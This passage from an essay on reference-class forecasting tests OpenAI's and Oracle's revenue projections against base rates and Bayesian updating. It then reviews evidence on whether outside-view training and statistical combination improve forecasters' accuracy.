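| Oracle cloud infrastructure, fiscal 2025 to 2030 | 75% | $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 0 |

Growth averaged 7.0% a year in the first class, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, and 5.7% in the third, with a standard deviation of 9.6%. In a broader class of more than 16,400 cases with starting sales of at least $6.5 billion, none reached 72.7% either. The growth rates and the projections all include inflation, so they can be compared without adjustment.

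All three projections are at the 100th percentile, as is any forecast above the fastest growth on record. Beyond that point the percentile doesn't measure how extreme a forecast is, so a projection of 300% a year would score the same as one of 75%.

The classes also leave out private companies, and OpenAI was private when it made its projections. A start-up that grows very fast before listing its shares enters the data only after it lists, when its fastest years may be over. The zeros therefore come from a population that did not include OpenAI, although that population is the best-documented one available.

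### Why 9.5 standard deviations misleads

OpenAI's 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the class average ((108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6). If growth rates followed a bell curve, the chance of a result that high would be roughly one in 10²¹. Mauboussin and Callahan call the outcome extraordinarily unlikely on that assumption, but growth rates have much fatter tails than a bell curve.

In their own reference class, about one case in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, which is 4.5 to 5 standard deviations above the average. A bell curve would put about one case in 380,000 there. Because the curve is already wrong by a factor of several hundred at that distance, it is useless for estimating the probability of growth 9.5 standard deviations above the average.

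A fat-tailed curve gives a very different answer. At 55% a year, sales multiply by about 9 in five years, and at 108% they multiply by 39. Suppose that each doubling of that multiple cuts the share of companies reaching it by three-quarters. If one company in a thousand reaches 9, about one in 19,000 reaches 39. The class would then contain about one such case on average, so finding none would not be surprising. A somewhat steeper tail would make the chance several times smaller, but it would still be in the range of one in tens of thousands. That justifies strong doubt, but evidence could still overturn it.

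### Starting from a base rate of zero

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a base rate as results arrive. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the projection comes true ÷ probability of the evidence if it fails)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the old odds are zero, the new odds are zero too, whatever the evidence. A forecaster who took the base rate literally would still put OpenAI's chance of reaching $145 billion in sales at zero on the day before the company reported that figure.

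Two conventional rules replace the zero with a small number. Each uses only N, the number of cases in which the event never happened:

- **3/N.** If an event had a probability of 3/N, then N independent cases would all fail to produce it about 5% of the time. A higher probability would make the empty record even more surprising, so 3/N is a reasonable upper limit.
- **1/(N+2).** This rule, which comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives an estimate, not a limit, and comes out at about a third of 3/N.

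Both rules assume independent cases, but the 18,897 cases come from only 2,229 companies, or about 8.5 each. A company with sales of $3 billion in 2001 and $3.2 billion in 2002 contributes two five-year periods that share four years, so the second adds little information. The table shows the results when N is the number of companies.

| N | 3/N | 1/(N+2) |
|---|---|---|
| 18,897 cases | 0.016% | 0.005% |
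| 2,229 companies | 0.13% | 0.045% |

Mauboussin and Callahan say that both rules put the probability below 0.1 percent. If N is the number of companies, 2,229, then 3/N is slightly above that. The right N is uncertain. It could be higher because a company that stayed in the class for decades provides several separate periods, or lower because a boom or recession affects many companies at once.

The relevance of the companies matters more than overlap. Most of the 2,229 were established businesses, such as retailers and manufacturers, with no chance of multiplying their sales by 39 in five years. Their failure to do so is weak evidence about a young company with a new product. If only 100 of them were in a position like OpenAI's, 3/N would be 3% and 1/(N+2) would be about 1%. Nobody has counted how many were, so the sensible starting probability could be anywhere from a few thousandths of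 a percent to about 1%.

Neither rule accounts for how far the projection lies beyond the record. For a given class, each rule assigns the same starting probability to growth of 73% and growth of 108%, although the second is much harder to achieve. The fat-tailed calculation distinguishes between them, but it requires an assumption about the tail.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $13 billion to about $100 billion in three years, multiplying by 2.3 in 2026, by 2 in 2027 and by 1.6 in 2028. Epoch AI looked for precedents among American companies of the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade or so, leaving out those that grew mainly through mergers.

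| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |
| OpenAI (projected) | 3 |

Along the way, these companies' revenue grew by about 30% in a typical year. Outside the United States, only ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, stood out. After adjusting for inflation, it took five years, growing about 58% a year, which is still slower than OpenAI's plan.

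The thresholds make some companies' growth look more impressive than it was and others' less. Nvidia took eight years, but nearly all of its growth came in two of them, when its sales grew 4.8-fold from $27 billion. OpenAI's plan required sales to grow 4.6-fold in 2026 and 2027 from a base half that size. Nvidia had therefore already done something as hard as the first two years of the plan, and only the addition of a third year was unprecedented.

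OpenAI's growth before 2025 had more precedents. Epoch AI found four American companies that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in about three years: the vaccine maker Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere, Uber and Google. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and none of the others has passed $40 billion. Four companies are too few for a reliable base rate, but they resemble OpenAI more than thousands of mature firms do. They suggest that a company can grow very fast to $10 billion and still stop well short of $100 billion.

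Epoch AI also asked where the money might come from. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $50 billion of its 2028 revenue, which equals 210 million subscriptions at the current price of its "Plus" plan. In April 2025 it had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds. Another route is to charge for productivity. If AI makes remote-compatible work 10% more productive, if such work is 20% of a world economy of $110 trillion, and if OpenAI captures 10% of the gain, the revenue is

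$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

Epoch AI calls its inputs speculative, and halving any one of them halves the result. The calculation shows that the market could be large enough for the projected growth, but as with Amazon's share of retail, that is not a reason to expect it.

### OpenAI's results so far

News about AI companies mostly concerns the revenue run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied up to a year. The reference classes contain recorded annual sales, and for a company that is growing quickly the two are far apart. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g each year, then

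recorded revenue over the past year = current run rate × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a company that triples every year, recorded revenue is only about 61% of the run rate.

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. In September OpenAI gave investors a figure of $70 billion, but the actual run rate was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $70 billion was an attempt to show OpenAI's revenue on the same basis as that of its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The two companies differ in how they record sales through cloud providers such as Microsoft. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists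 the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $50 billion is therefore the figure to compare with OpenAI's recorded sales.

These run rates allow a rough estimate of recorded revenue for 2026. You and Bye's figures imply that OpenAI started the year at a run rate of about $21 billion. If that rose to about $41 billion in August and $50 billion in September, then stayed flat, OpenAI would record about $36 billion for the year, compared with about $30 billion in the 2025 plan. It therefore appears to be ahead of that plan, which was already unprecedented.

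OpenAI's projections have also risen. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives $105 billion of revenue for 2027, up from about $60 billion in the 2025 plan. The article, which describes its figures as unverified, also gives $45 billion of cash burn for 2026, compared with the expected $17 billion that Mauboussin and Callahan had cited. Faster growth is apparently costing OpenAI much more than it planned.

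The table shows how much growth OpenAI still needs, year by year, to meet its original projections.

| Starting point | To reach $145 billion in 2029 | To reach $200 billion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: $3.7 billion | 108% a year for 5 years | 94% a year for 6 years |
| 2025: $13 billion | 83% a year for 4 years | 73% a year for 5 years |
| 2026: $36 billion (rough estimate) | 59% a year for 3 years | 54% a year for 4 years |
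| 2027: $105 billion (unverified projection) | 18% a year for 2 years | 24% a year for 3 years |

Growth of 59% a year from $36 billion is still extreme, since only one company that large has grown by more than 45% a year for five years in the data on the world's largest companies. But OpenAI's growth would be over three years rather than five, and it enters that period after nearly tripling its sales.

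### Signs of a slowdown

The clearest evidence that AI companies' growth may be slowing comes from Anthropic. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus showed recorded revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing showed that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), after growing 144% in the second.

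Even the slower growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. OpenAI's projected growth of 72.7% a year is equivalent to less than 15% a quarter. The slower rate is therefore well above what such projections require, if it slows no further.

One quarter isn't enough to settle that. If Anthropic's growth rate kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, as it just did, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion a year. If growth instead held at 47% a quarter, revenue would pass $100 billion a quarter before the end of 2027.

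Comparing the recorded figure with the run rate suggests that growth within the quarter was slower than 47% implies. You and Bye cite a run rate of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. If that reflects July's sales, they were about $5.4 billion, which leaves $11.6 billion for August and September together. Monthly growth would then have been about 4.5%, or about 70% a year, and most of the 47% would have come from growth in the spring and in July. This estimate is fragile, because growth after July could have been faster if the run rate was based on only the last week of that month.

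Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic put their effect at about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them revenue would have grown by about 52%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames models weaker than rivals', customers' dislike of some releases and possibly a seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If customers were moving to OpenAI, Anthropic's bad quarter is not evidence against OpenAI's projection.

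You and Bye therefore add the two companies together, so that customers who move from one to the other don't affect the total. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Growth may have slowed slightly within 2026, when the first near-doubling took three months and the second about four. You and Bye warn against taking those dates and figures literally.

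### How far record growth should move the odds

OpenAI's sales multiplied by 3.5 in 2025. To apply Bayes' theorem, we compare how often such a first year occurs among companies that multiply their sales by 39 in five years and among companies that don't. Suppose it occurs in 30% of the first group, since such growth usually comes early. For the second group, we estimated earlier that companies with more than $10 billion of sales double them about once in 2,500 years of company history. Smaller companies double more often, but more than tripling is harder than doubling, so one in 2,000 is a plausible guess for companies of OpenAI's size in 2024. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 × 2,000 = 600, or 150 if the true rate is one in 500.

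| Starting probability | After 2025, likelihood ratio 150 | After 2025, likelihood ratio 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (1/(N+2), all cases) | 0.8% | 3% |
| 0.045% (1/(N+2), companies) | 6% | 21% |
| 0.13% (3/N, companies) | 17% | 45% |

One record year raises the probability by a factor of hundreds, but the conclusion depends on the starting number. Someone who starts at 0.005% should still bet heavily against OpenAI, while someone who starts at 0.13% should be close to undecided. The difference between the two rules seems minor when the base rate is zero, but it becomes the main source of disagreement once strong evidence arrives.

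The second record year is much weaker evidence of success than the first. A company that has just more than tripled its sales is far more likely than others to grow quickly again, whether or not it sustains that growth for five years. If the probability of nearly tripling again is 40% for a company that will succeed and 5% for one that has had such a first year but will fail, the likelihood ratio is 8. Reusing the first year's ratio of 600 would count OpenAI's momentum twice. A ratio of 8 raises the middle row's 21% to 68%, and the table's probabilities then range from 6% to 87%.

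The same calculation works for a slowdown, with a ratio below 1. If a disappointing quarter is half as likely for a company that will succeed as for one that will fail, the probability of success falls from 68% to 52%. That is a large change for one quarter, though much smaller than the effect of a record year.

Other good news may already be in the sales figures. Mauboussin and Callahan mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than any earlier service they list. This fast adoption came before OpenAI recorded its $3.7 billion in sales in 2024 and contributed to the growth since then, so a forecaster who has counted the sales should give the adoption little additional weight.

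The likelihood ratios here are guesses, but they are enough to show that a forecaster should no longer put the chance of $145 billion in 2029 at 0.1%, and that even two record years don't make it very likely.

### Oracle's orders

Unlike OpenAI, Oracle had signed contracts as evidence for its projections in 2025. By the quarter ending in August 2026, its remaining performance obligations (contracted sales not yet recorded as revenue) had reached $664 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle expects about half of that to become revenue within 36 months, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a report by the financial journalist 龙 on the company's September call with analysts. That averages about $110 billion a year, compared with total sales of about $67 billion in fiscal 2026. By comparison, Amazon's $19.3 billion of orders at the end of 2018 averaged about $6 billion a year,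 less than a quarter of its cloud sales that year.

The business is also growing on schedule. Cloud infrastructure revenue was $7.39 billion in the August quarter, up 121% from a year earlier. The previous quarter's growth was 93%, according to 方 (2026), in *甲骨文調升財測目標至 2250 億美元 股價聞訊飆漲逾一成*. Steady growth of 75% a year from $10 billion requires $30.8 billion in fiscal 2027. Four quarters at $7.39 billion would come to $29.6 billion, so Oracle needs very little further growth to stay on that path this year. After that, it has to grow the business more than fivefold in three years.

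The comparison with past companies is harsher on Oracle than on OpenAI because Oracle's projection covers one division. Divisions can grow faster than whole companies, since the rest of the company can finance them and a small division in a large firm has more room to expand. In October 2026, Oracle (2026) set an outlook of more than $225 billion for total revenue in fiscal 2030, which implies growth of 31% a year from $57.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Amazon grew by 29% a year from 2015 to 2020, starting from $107 billion. Oracle's plan for the whole company is therefore close to a known case, even though its projection for the division is beyond every precedent.

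Nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion in orders comes from one contract with OpenAI, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026), although orders from other customers more than doubled over the past year. If OpenAI misses its projections, it may be unable to pay for all the computing power it has ordered, so Oracle's projections depend partly on OpenAI's. Suppose OpenAI has a 40% chance of meeting its projections, and Oracle has a 60% chance of meeting its own if OpenAI succeeds and a 10% chance if it fails. Oracle's overall chance is then 30%, and the chance that both succeed is 24%. Multiplying 40% by 30%, as if the outcomes were independent, would give only 12%.

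Oracle also has to build the data centers before it can record the revenue. In fiscal 2026 it spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in, and in July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). Mauboussin and Callahan use a second reference class here, Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, of which only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Because the projection has cloud infrastructure revenue growing 75% a year, finishing one year late would leave that revenue at about $95 billion in fiscal 2030, 43% below the projection, even if every customer paid.

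### Two ways to read the record so far

The old reference classes may no longer describe companies like these. Growth at the two leading AI companies sped up in 2025 and again in 2026, whereas nearly every other company's growth slows as it gets larger. Nvidia may soon provide a partial precedent. If its sales stay at the level of the quarter ending in July 2026, they will have grown by about 70% a year over the five years from fiscal 2023, starting from $27 billion. Epoch AI also notes that six of the seven companies it studied reached $100 billion within the past fifteen years, so large companies may be growing faster than they used to. That could also explain why Amazon beat a forecast that had no precedent at the time.

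The other reading is that only the easy years have passed. Growth rates vary less among larger companies, and OpenAI's own plan assumed that its growth would slow each year. Tesla's sales were closer to Musk's path after seven years than at the start, but then fell far behind it. You and Bye describe a mechanism that would produce the same pattern in AI. ChatGPT's release caused revenue to jump in 2023, and growth then settled at a threefold increase in 2024. Coding agents, which write software with little supervision, may have caused a second jump that will fade once most programmers have them. Growth would then depend on whether AI becomes good enough at other office work to cause another jump.

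They also point out that the current pace cannot last long. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. The two readings differ on whether growth will slow before or after the companies reach their projections.

Results up to 2026 do little to show which reading is right, because both allow for spectacular early growth. The case for the first reading is stronger for the next year than for the years after it. The computing power is under construction, the customers are paying and OpenAI's run rate is already $50 billion. The record of large companies still matters for the end of the decade. Even if OpenAI records $105 billion in 2027, it will need to grow 24% a year for three more years to reach $200 billion. That would be very rare for a company of that size, though Amazon has done it.

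A forecaster can combine both readings by relying on current results for 2027 and giving the base rates more weight in each later year. OpenAI's recorded revenue for 2027 will be the most informative number. Sales near $105 billion would be strong evidence that the growth spurt was continuing, while sales near $55 billion, little more than the September 2026 run rate, would be strong evidence that it was ending.

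## Do forecasters do better when they are shown the distribution?

A forecaster who compares OpenAI's recent results with the record of large companies has to combine the two by judgement, as does an analyst who looks up base rates before settling on a number. Past data suggest that moving extreme forecasts towards the average would usually have improved them, but people who see the distribution may not make that move, or may move by the wrong amount. Kahneman's textbook team, for example, heard the base rate and carried on with its plan. Some experiments measure only whether people change their forecasts, while others measure whether the forecasts are accurate.

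### Investors who compared a deal with earlier ones

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies, the first with private-equity investors, who buy companies hoping to sell them later at a profit. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of this kind. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on an investment it was already working on by listing the steps and milestones from beginning to end. The median forecast was a return of about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar investments, noting how good each category was compared with the current deal and what it had returned on average. The forecast for the current deal was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

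The investors then sharply lowered their forecasts, according to *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a summary by the training company Simple Model of the account in David Epstein's book *Range*. The summary gives a smaller gap, with investors expecting their own deals to return 50% more than similar ones. The 50% is probably misstated in one of the two accounts.

Lovallo and colleagues conclude that a reference class works better than a few familiar analogies, and McKinsey Quarterly calls the investors' outside view more accurate. But neither account gives the deals' eventual returns, so we can't tell whether the lower forecasts were more accurate.

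The right size of the revision also depends on how much the investors knew. Suppose they expected 50% from their own deal and similar deals had returned 24%. Kahneman and Tversky's rule lowers the forecast to about 32% if the predictive correlation is 0.3, but only to about 45% if it is 0.8. An investor so shocked by the 24% figure that they adopted it as their forecast would have ignored everything the team had learned about the company.

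### Predicting film revenues

The second study did measure accuracy. Lovallo describes it in McKinsey's interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*. To predict a film's US revenue, the researchers used a reference class of 40 other films, chosen by genre, actors and story line. People who had seen little more than a poster and a short description rated how similar the film was to those in the class. The researchers added these ratings to a regression that already used standard predictors, such as the film's budget and whether it was an action film. The average error was 25%, and the researchers found that their method beat ordinary regression models.

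A simple way to use such ratings is to give the most similar cases the most weight:

forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) ÷ sum of similarities

If three earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $220 million, and raters scored their similarity to the new film at 8, 5 and 2, the forecast is (320 + 500 + 440) ÷ 15 = $84 million. The plain average is $120 million.

Lovallo thought the method could cut a film studio's error by 75%, from the 100% that a studio head gave as his own average error to 25%. The comparison is loose because the studio head's example was a film that he expected to earn $100 million but that earned $50 million or $150 million, a miss of 50% of the forecast. The 25% is also the error left after fitting a regression. If the researchers measured it on the same films they used to fit the regression, the error on new films would be larger.

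The raters only judged similarity, and a formula produced the forecasts, so the raters never saw a distribution or made a forecast themselves. The study is therefore good evidence for using a reference class, but it provides hardly any evidence about what forecasters do when someone shows them one. The studio head usually based a forecast on one earlier film and had never used more than two. Discouragingly, he declined Lovallo's offer of a free trial because he did not want evidence that he should have made different choices.

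### Comparison cases from memory

Theising and colleagues object that Lovallo and colleagues relied on a subjective choice of similar cases, as did Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's earlier procedure for forecasting from analogies. The cases people recall most easily may not be typical (availability bias).

Suppose half of a firm's past deals returned 40% and the other half returned nothing, for an average of 20%. An investor who remembers successes twice as readily as failures will estimate the average at (2 × 40 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 27%. If the investor then corrects an optimistic forecast towards 27% instead of 20%, the correction goes in the right direction but is too small.

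Lovallo advises a team to agree on the reference cases before anyone sees the result. That prevents people from swapping cases until they like the result, but it doesn't help if everyone on the team has forgotten the same failures. A forecaster of sales growth can avoid that by taking cases from a database, as Theising and colleagues did.

Using records of past cases doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. According to Lovallo, the British government requires a reference class for transport projects. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, studied a large public project for which reference class forecasting still gave an inaccurate estimate. One miss is weak evidence against the method, since even a perfectly calibrated 80% range misses one time in five.

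### An hour of training

The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or a control group. The course took less than an hour and taught forecasters to look for comparison classes and base rates, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

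The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). For a yes-or-no question it comes to

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the outcome that occurred)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The table shows the average scores of forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in the year.

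| Tournament year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Trained forecasters did better every year, with new questions each time. The gains are small in absolute terms but worthwhile for an hour of training. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.42 corresponds to giving 54% to the outcome that occurred, and a score of 0.38 to giving 56%.

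Part of the gain may come from differences in who dropped out. In the third year, about 300 people working alone started in each group, according to *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022). Only 97 trained and 116 untrained forecasters appear in the results. If the course put off some less committed forecasters, the trained group would look better even if it had learned nothing. But the difference in dropout is modest, and in the second year more trained than untrained forecasters stayed.

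The bigger difficulty is knowing which part of the course helped. In the first year, Chang and colleagues gave a third group a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases, and whose description doesn't mention base rates. The 113 forecasters who took it also scored 0.38, 11% better than the untrained group. Learning about comparison classes was therefore no better than learning to think through scenarios, which is closer to a careful inside view. Chang and colleagues combined the two courses from the second year, so the later results can't separate their effects.

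According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, forecasters over three years of a tournament were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced that to 1. The finance chiefs who forecast the stock market were far more overconfident. Chang and colleagues' volunteers answered many questions a year and could see their scores, which may explain some of the difference.

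### What accurate forecasters write

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick boxes showing which principles they had used. They ticked comparison classes for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, or about 9%. Those forecasts had an average standardized penalty of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked and 0.49 for the untrained group (lower is better, and the scale adjusts for question difficulty).

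Another row in the same data is a reason not to read this as cause and effect. Forecasters who ticked "post-mortem analysis" had a penalty of 1.04 on those forecasts, the worst of all. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast. Similarly, people may use a comparison class mainly when a good one is easy to find.

Karvetski and colleagues distrusted the tick boxes because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgement, so they examined what forecasters had written. One question from 2019 asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile within about three months. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took a crude outside view, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

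To detect the use of comparison classes automatically, the researchers trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which used one. Words such as "average", "last" and "year" were strong clues. The program then gave every explanation a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers correlated each forecaster's average score with their accuracy.

| | 2019 tournament | 2010–2015 tournaments |
|---|---|---|
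| Forecasters | 485 paid online workers | 1,948 yearly records of volunteers, including top performers |
| First explanations analysed | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of comparison-class score with accuracy | 0.18 | 0.32 |

In the second set, no other feature of the writing had a higher correlation with accuracy. In the fourth year alone, the program's score correlated with accuracy at 0.33, and forecasters' own tick boxes at 0.15. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29, so many people who thought they were using a comparison class apparently weren't, or didn't write it down.

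A correlation of 0.32 means that the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Some of that tenth is probably due to effort, since people who wrote more also scored much higher on comparison classes. Some of it is due to the sample, which includes "superforecasters", whom the organisers had picked for their past accuracy and placed in teams. Both selection and teamwork are associated with better forecasts for reasons other than the use of comparison classes.

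In the fourth year of the tournaments, the organisers told some trained forecasters that they would be judged by how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Those working alone had an average standardized accuracy of 0.00, compared with 0.01 for trained forecasters without this requirement. For teams the figures were 0.18 and 0.21. But across all the conditions, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that the requirement raised accuracy by 0.04, less than half the 0.09 from training, and added about 21 words to each explanation. Similarly, requiring an investment bank's analysts to quote a base rate in every report might lengthen the reports without improving the forecasts much.

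### From politics to sales growth

About 70% of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament concerned politics and international relations, and 14% concerned economics and finance. The economics and finance examples that Karvetski and colleagues give are about stock indexes and monetary policy, not company sales. The average question stayed open for 97 days.

The tournaments probably understate how much the outside view would help long-range growth forecasts, because their questions had short horizons. Analysts beat statistical formulas over short periods and lose to them over longer ones, so an analyst has more to gain from the outside view on a five-year forecast than on next quarter's. Growth forecasters also have better data. Base rates for sales growth already exist for companies of every size, whereas someone asking how often a country's president appoints a prime minister within ten weeks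 has to assemble the cases.

Other differences suggest that analysts would benefit less. A volunteer answering a question about an unfamiliar country may have no idea of the base rate, but an analyst who covers 3M knows how fast it has grown for decades. Tournament forecasters had no reason to aim for anything but a good score, while analysts may gain from pleasing the companies they cover.

Sales forecasts also require a different kind of answer from tournament questions. If missile launches of a certain kind happen in 10% of three-month periods, 10% is a usable forecast. An analyst who learns that 10% of similar companies grew faster than 20% a year still has to turn that into a single number, which requires an estimate of the predictive correlation. The tournaments make it likely that outside-view training would help analysts somewhat, but they didn't test this step, so they can't show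 how much to revise a sales forecast.

### Combining analysts with statistical forecasts

A formula can make the revision instead of the analyst. Suppose that an analyst and a statistical method both make unbiased forecasts, with typical errors of a and s, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The most accurate weighted average gives the analyst a weight of

(s² − r × a × s) ÷ (a² + s² − 2 × r × a × s)

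and gives the rest to the statistical forecast. With typical errors of 10 points for the analyst and 14 for the statistical method, and a correlation of 0.2, the analyst gets a weight of 0.70, and the combined forecast has a typical error of 8.9 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.81 and the error to 9.7, so the combination barely beats the analyst alone.

The statistical forecast gets no weight once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors reaches a ÷ s, which is 0.71 here. If the statistical forecast is the class average, a sound analyst's errors would have exactly this correlation with its errors, because the analyst has already used all the information the class provides. Adding the class average to an analyst's forecast therefore helps only to the extent that the analyst has neglected or misused it.

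The work closest to an outside view forecasts earnings rather than sales. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* describes a method that finds past companies with similar earnings histories and uses the median of their later earnings as the forecast. A 2021 version, *Forecasting Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbor Matching*, tests the method on data from 1978 to 2018 and finds that its average one-year error is about 27% smaller than that of a popular regression model. That is encouraging for reference classes, but it compares two statistical methods and doesn't show whether seeing the matches would improve an analyst's forecast.

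*Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too optimistic on average compared with a machine-learning benchmark, and more so at longer horizons. Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that predicted share returns better than most human analysts. People still did better where knowledge of the particular business mattered, for example with companies in financial distress, and adding their forecasts to the machine's improved accuracy and removed many of the extreme errors. These results fit the idea that analysts have real information but use it badly. However, the studies cover earnings and share prices, which are harder to predict than sales, and their models use much more information than a reference class provides.

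### The missing test

Nobody had tested the most direct application, correcting analysts' sales forecasts with reference classes, when Theising and colleagues proposed it as future research. Theising still listed it as an open task in May 2024. It would combine the two halves of the existing work, the backtest of reference classes and the record of analysts' forecasts:

1. Collect analysts' sales forecasts as they stood on the day of issue, including those for companies that later failed or merged.
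2. Build a reference class for each company from cases whose outcomes were known on that day.
3. Estimate the share of the forecast's distance from the class average to keep, using only earlier years.
4. Compare the errors of three forecasts in the following years: the analyst's, the class average and the corrected one.

The average gain might be small. For the three-year sales forecasts in *The Base Rate Book*, again assuming a correlation of 0.3 with the results, the correction would reduce the typical error from 18.0 points to 17.8, or about 1%. If the errors follow bell curves, it would take roughly 700 independent forecasts to distinguish that gain from chance. Forecasts for the same years are far from independent, because one recession can throw off hundreds of them.

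The same correction lowers a forecast by more than six points if it is 20 points above the class average. A useful test would therefore report results for extreme forecasts separately. It would also distinguish the effect of shrinking forecasts toward that average from the effect of removing general optimism, which the 1% figure does not include.

Data for the longest horizons would be hard to find. When Theising and colleagues compared analysts' forecasts for 3M and Amazon with the companies' reference classes, they had to stop at three years because far too few analysts had published longer forecasts. One-year forecasts are plentiful, but analysts know most about the coming year, so they have the least to gain from a correction.
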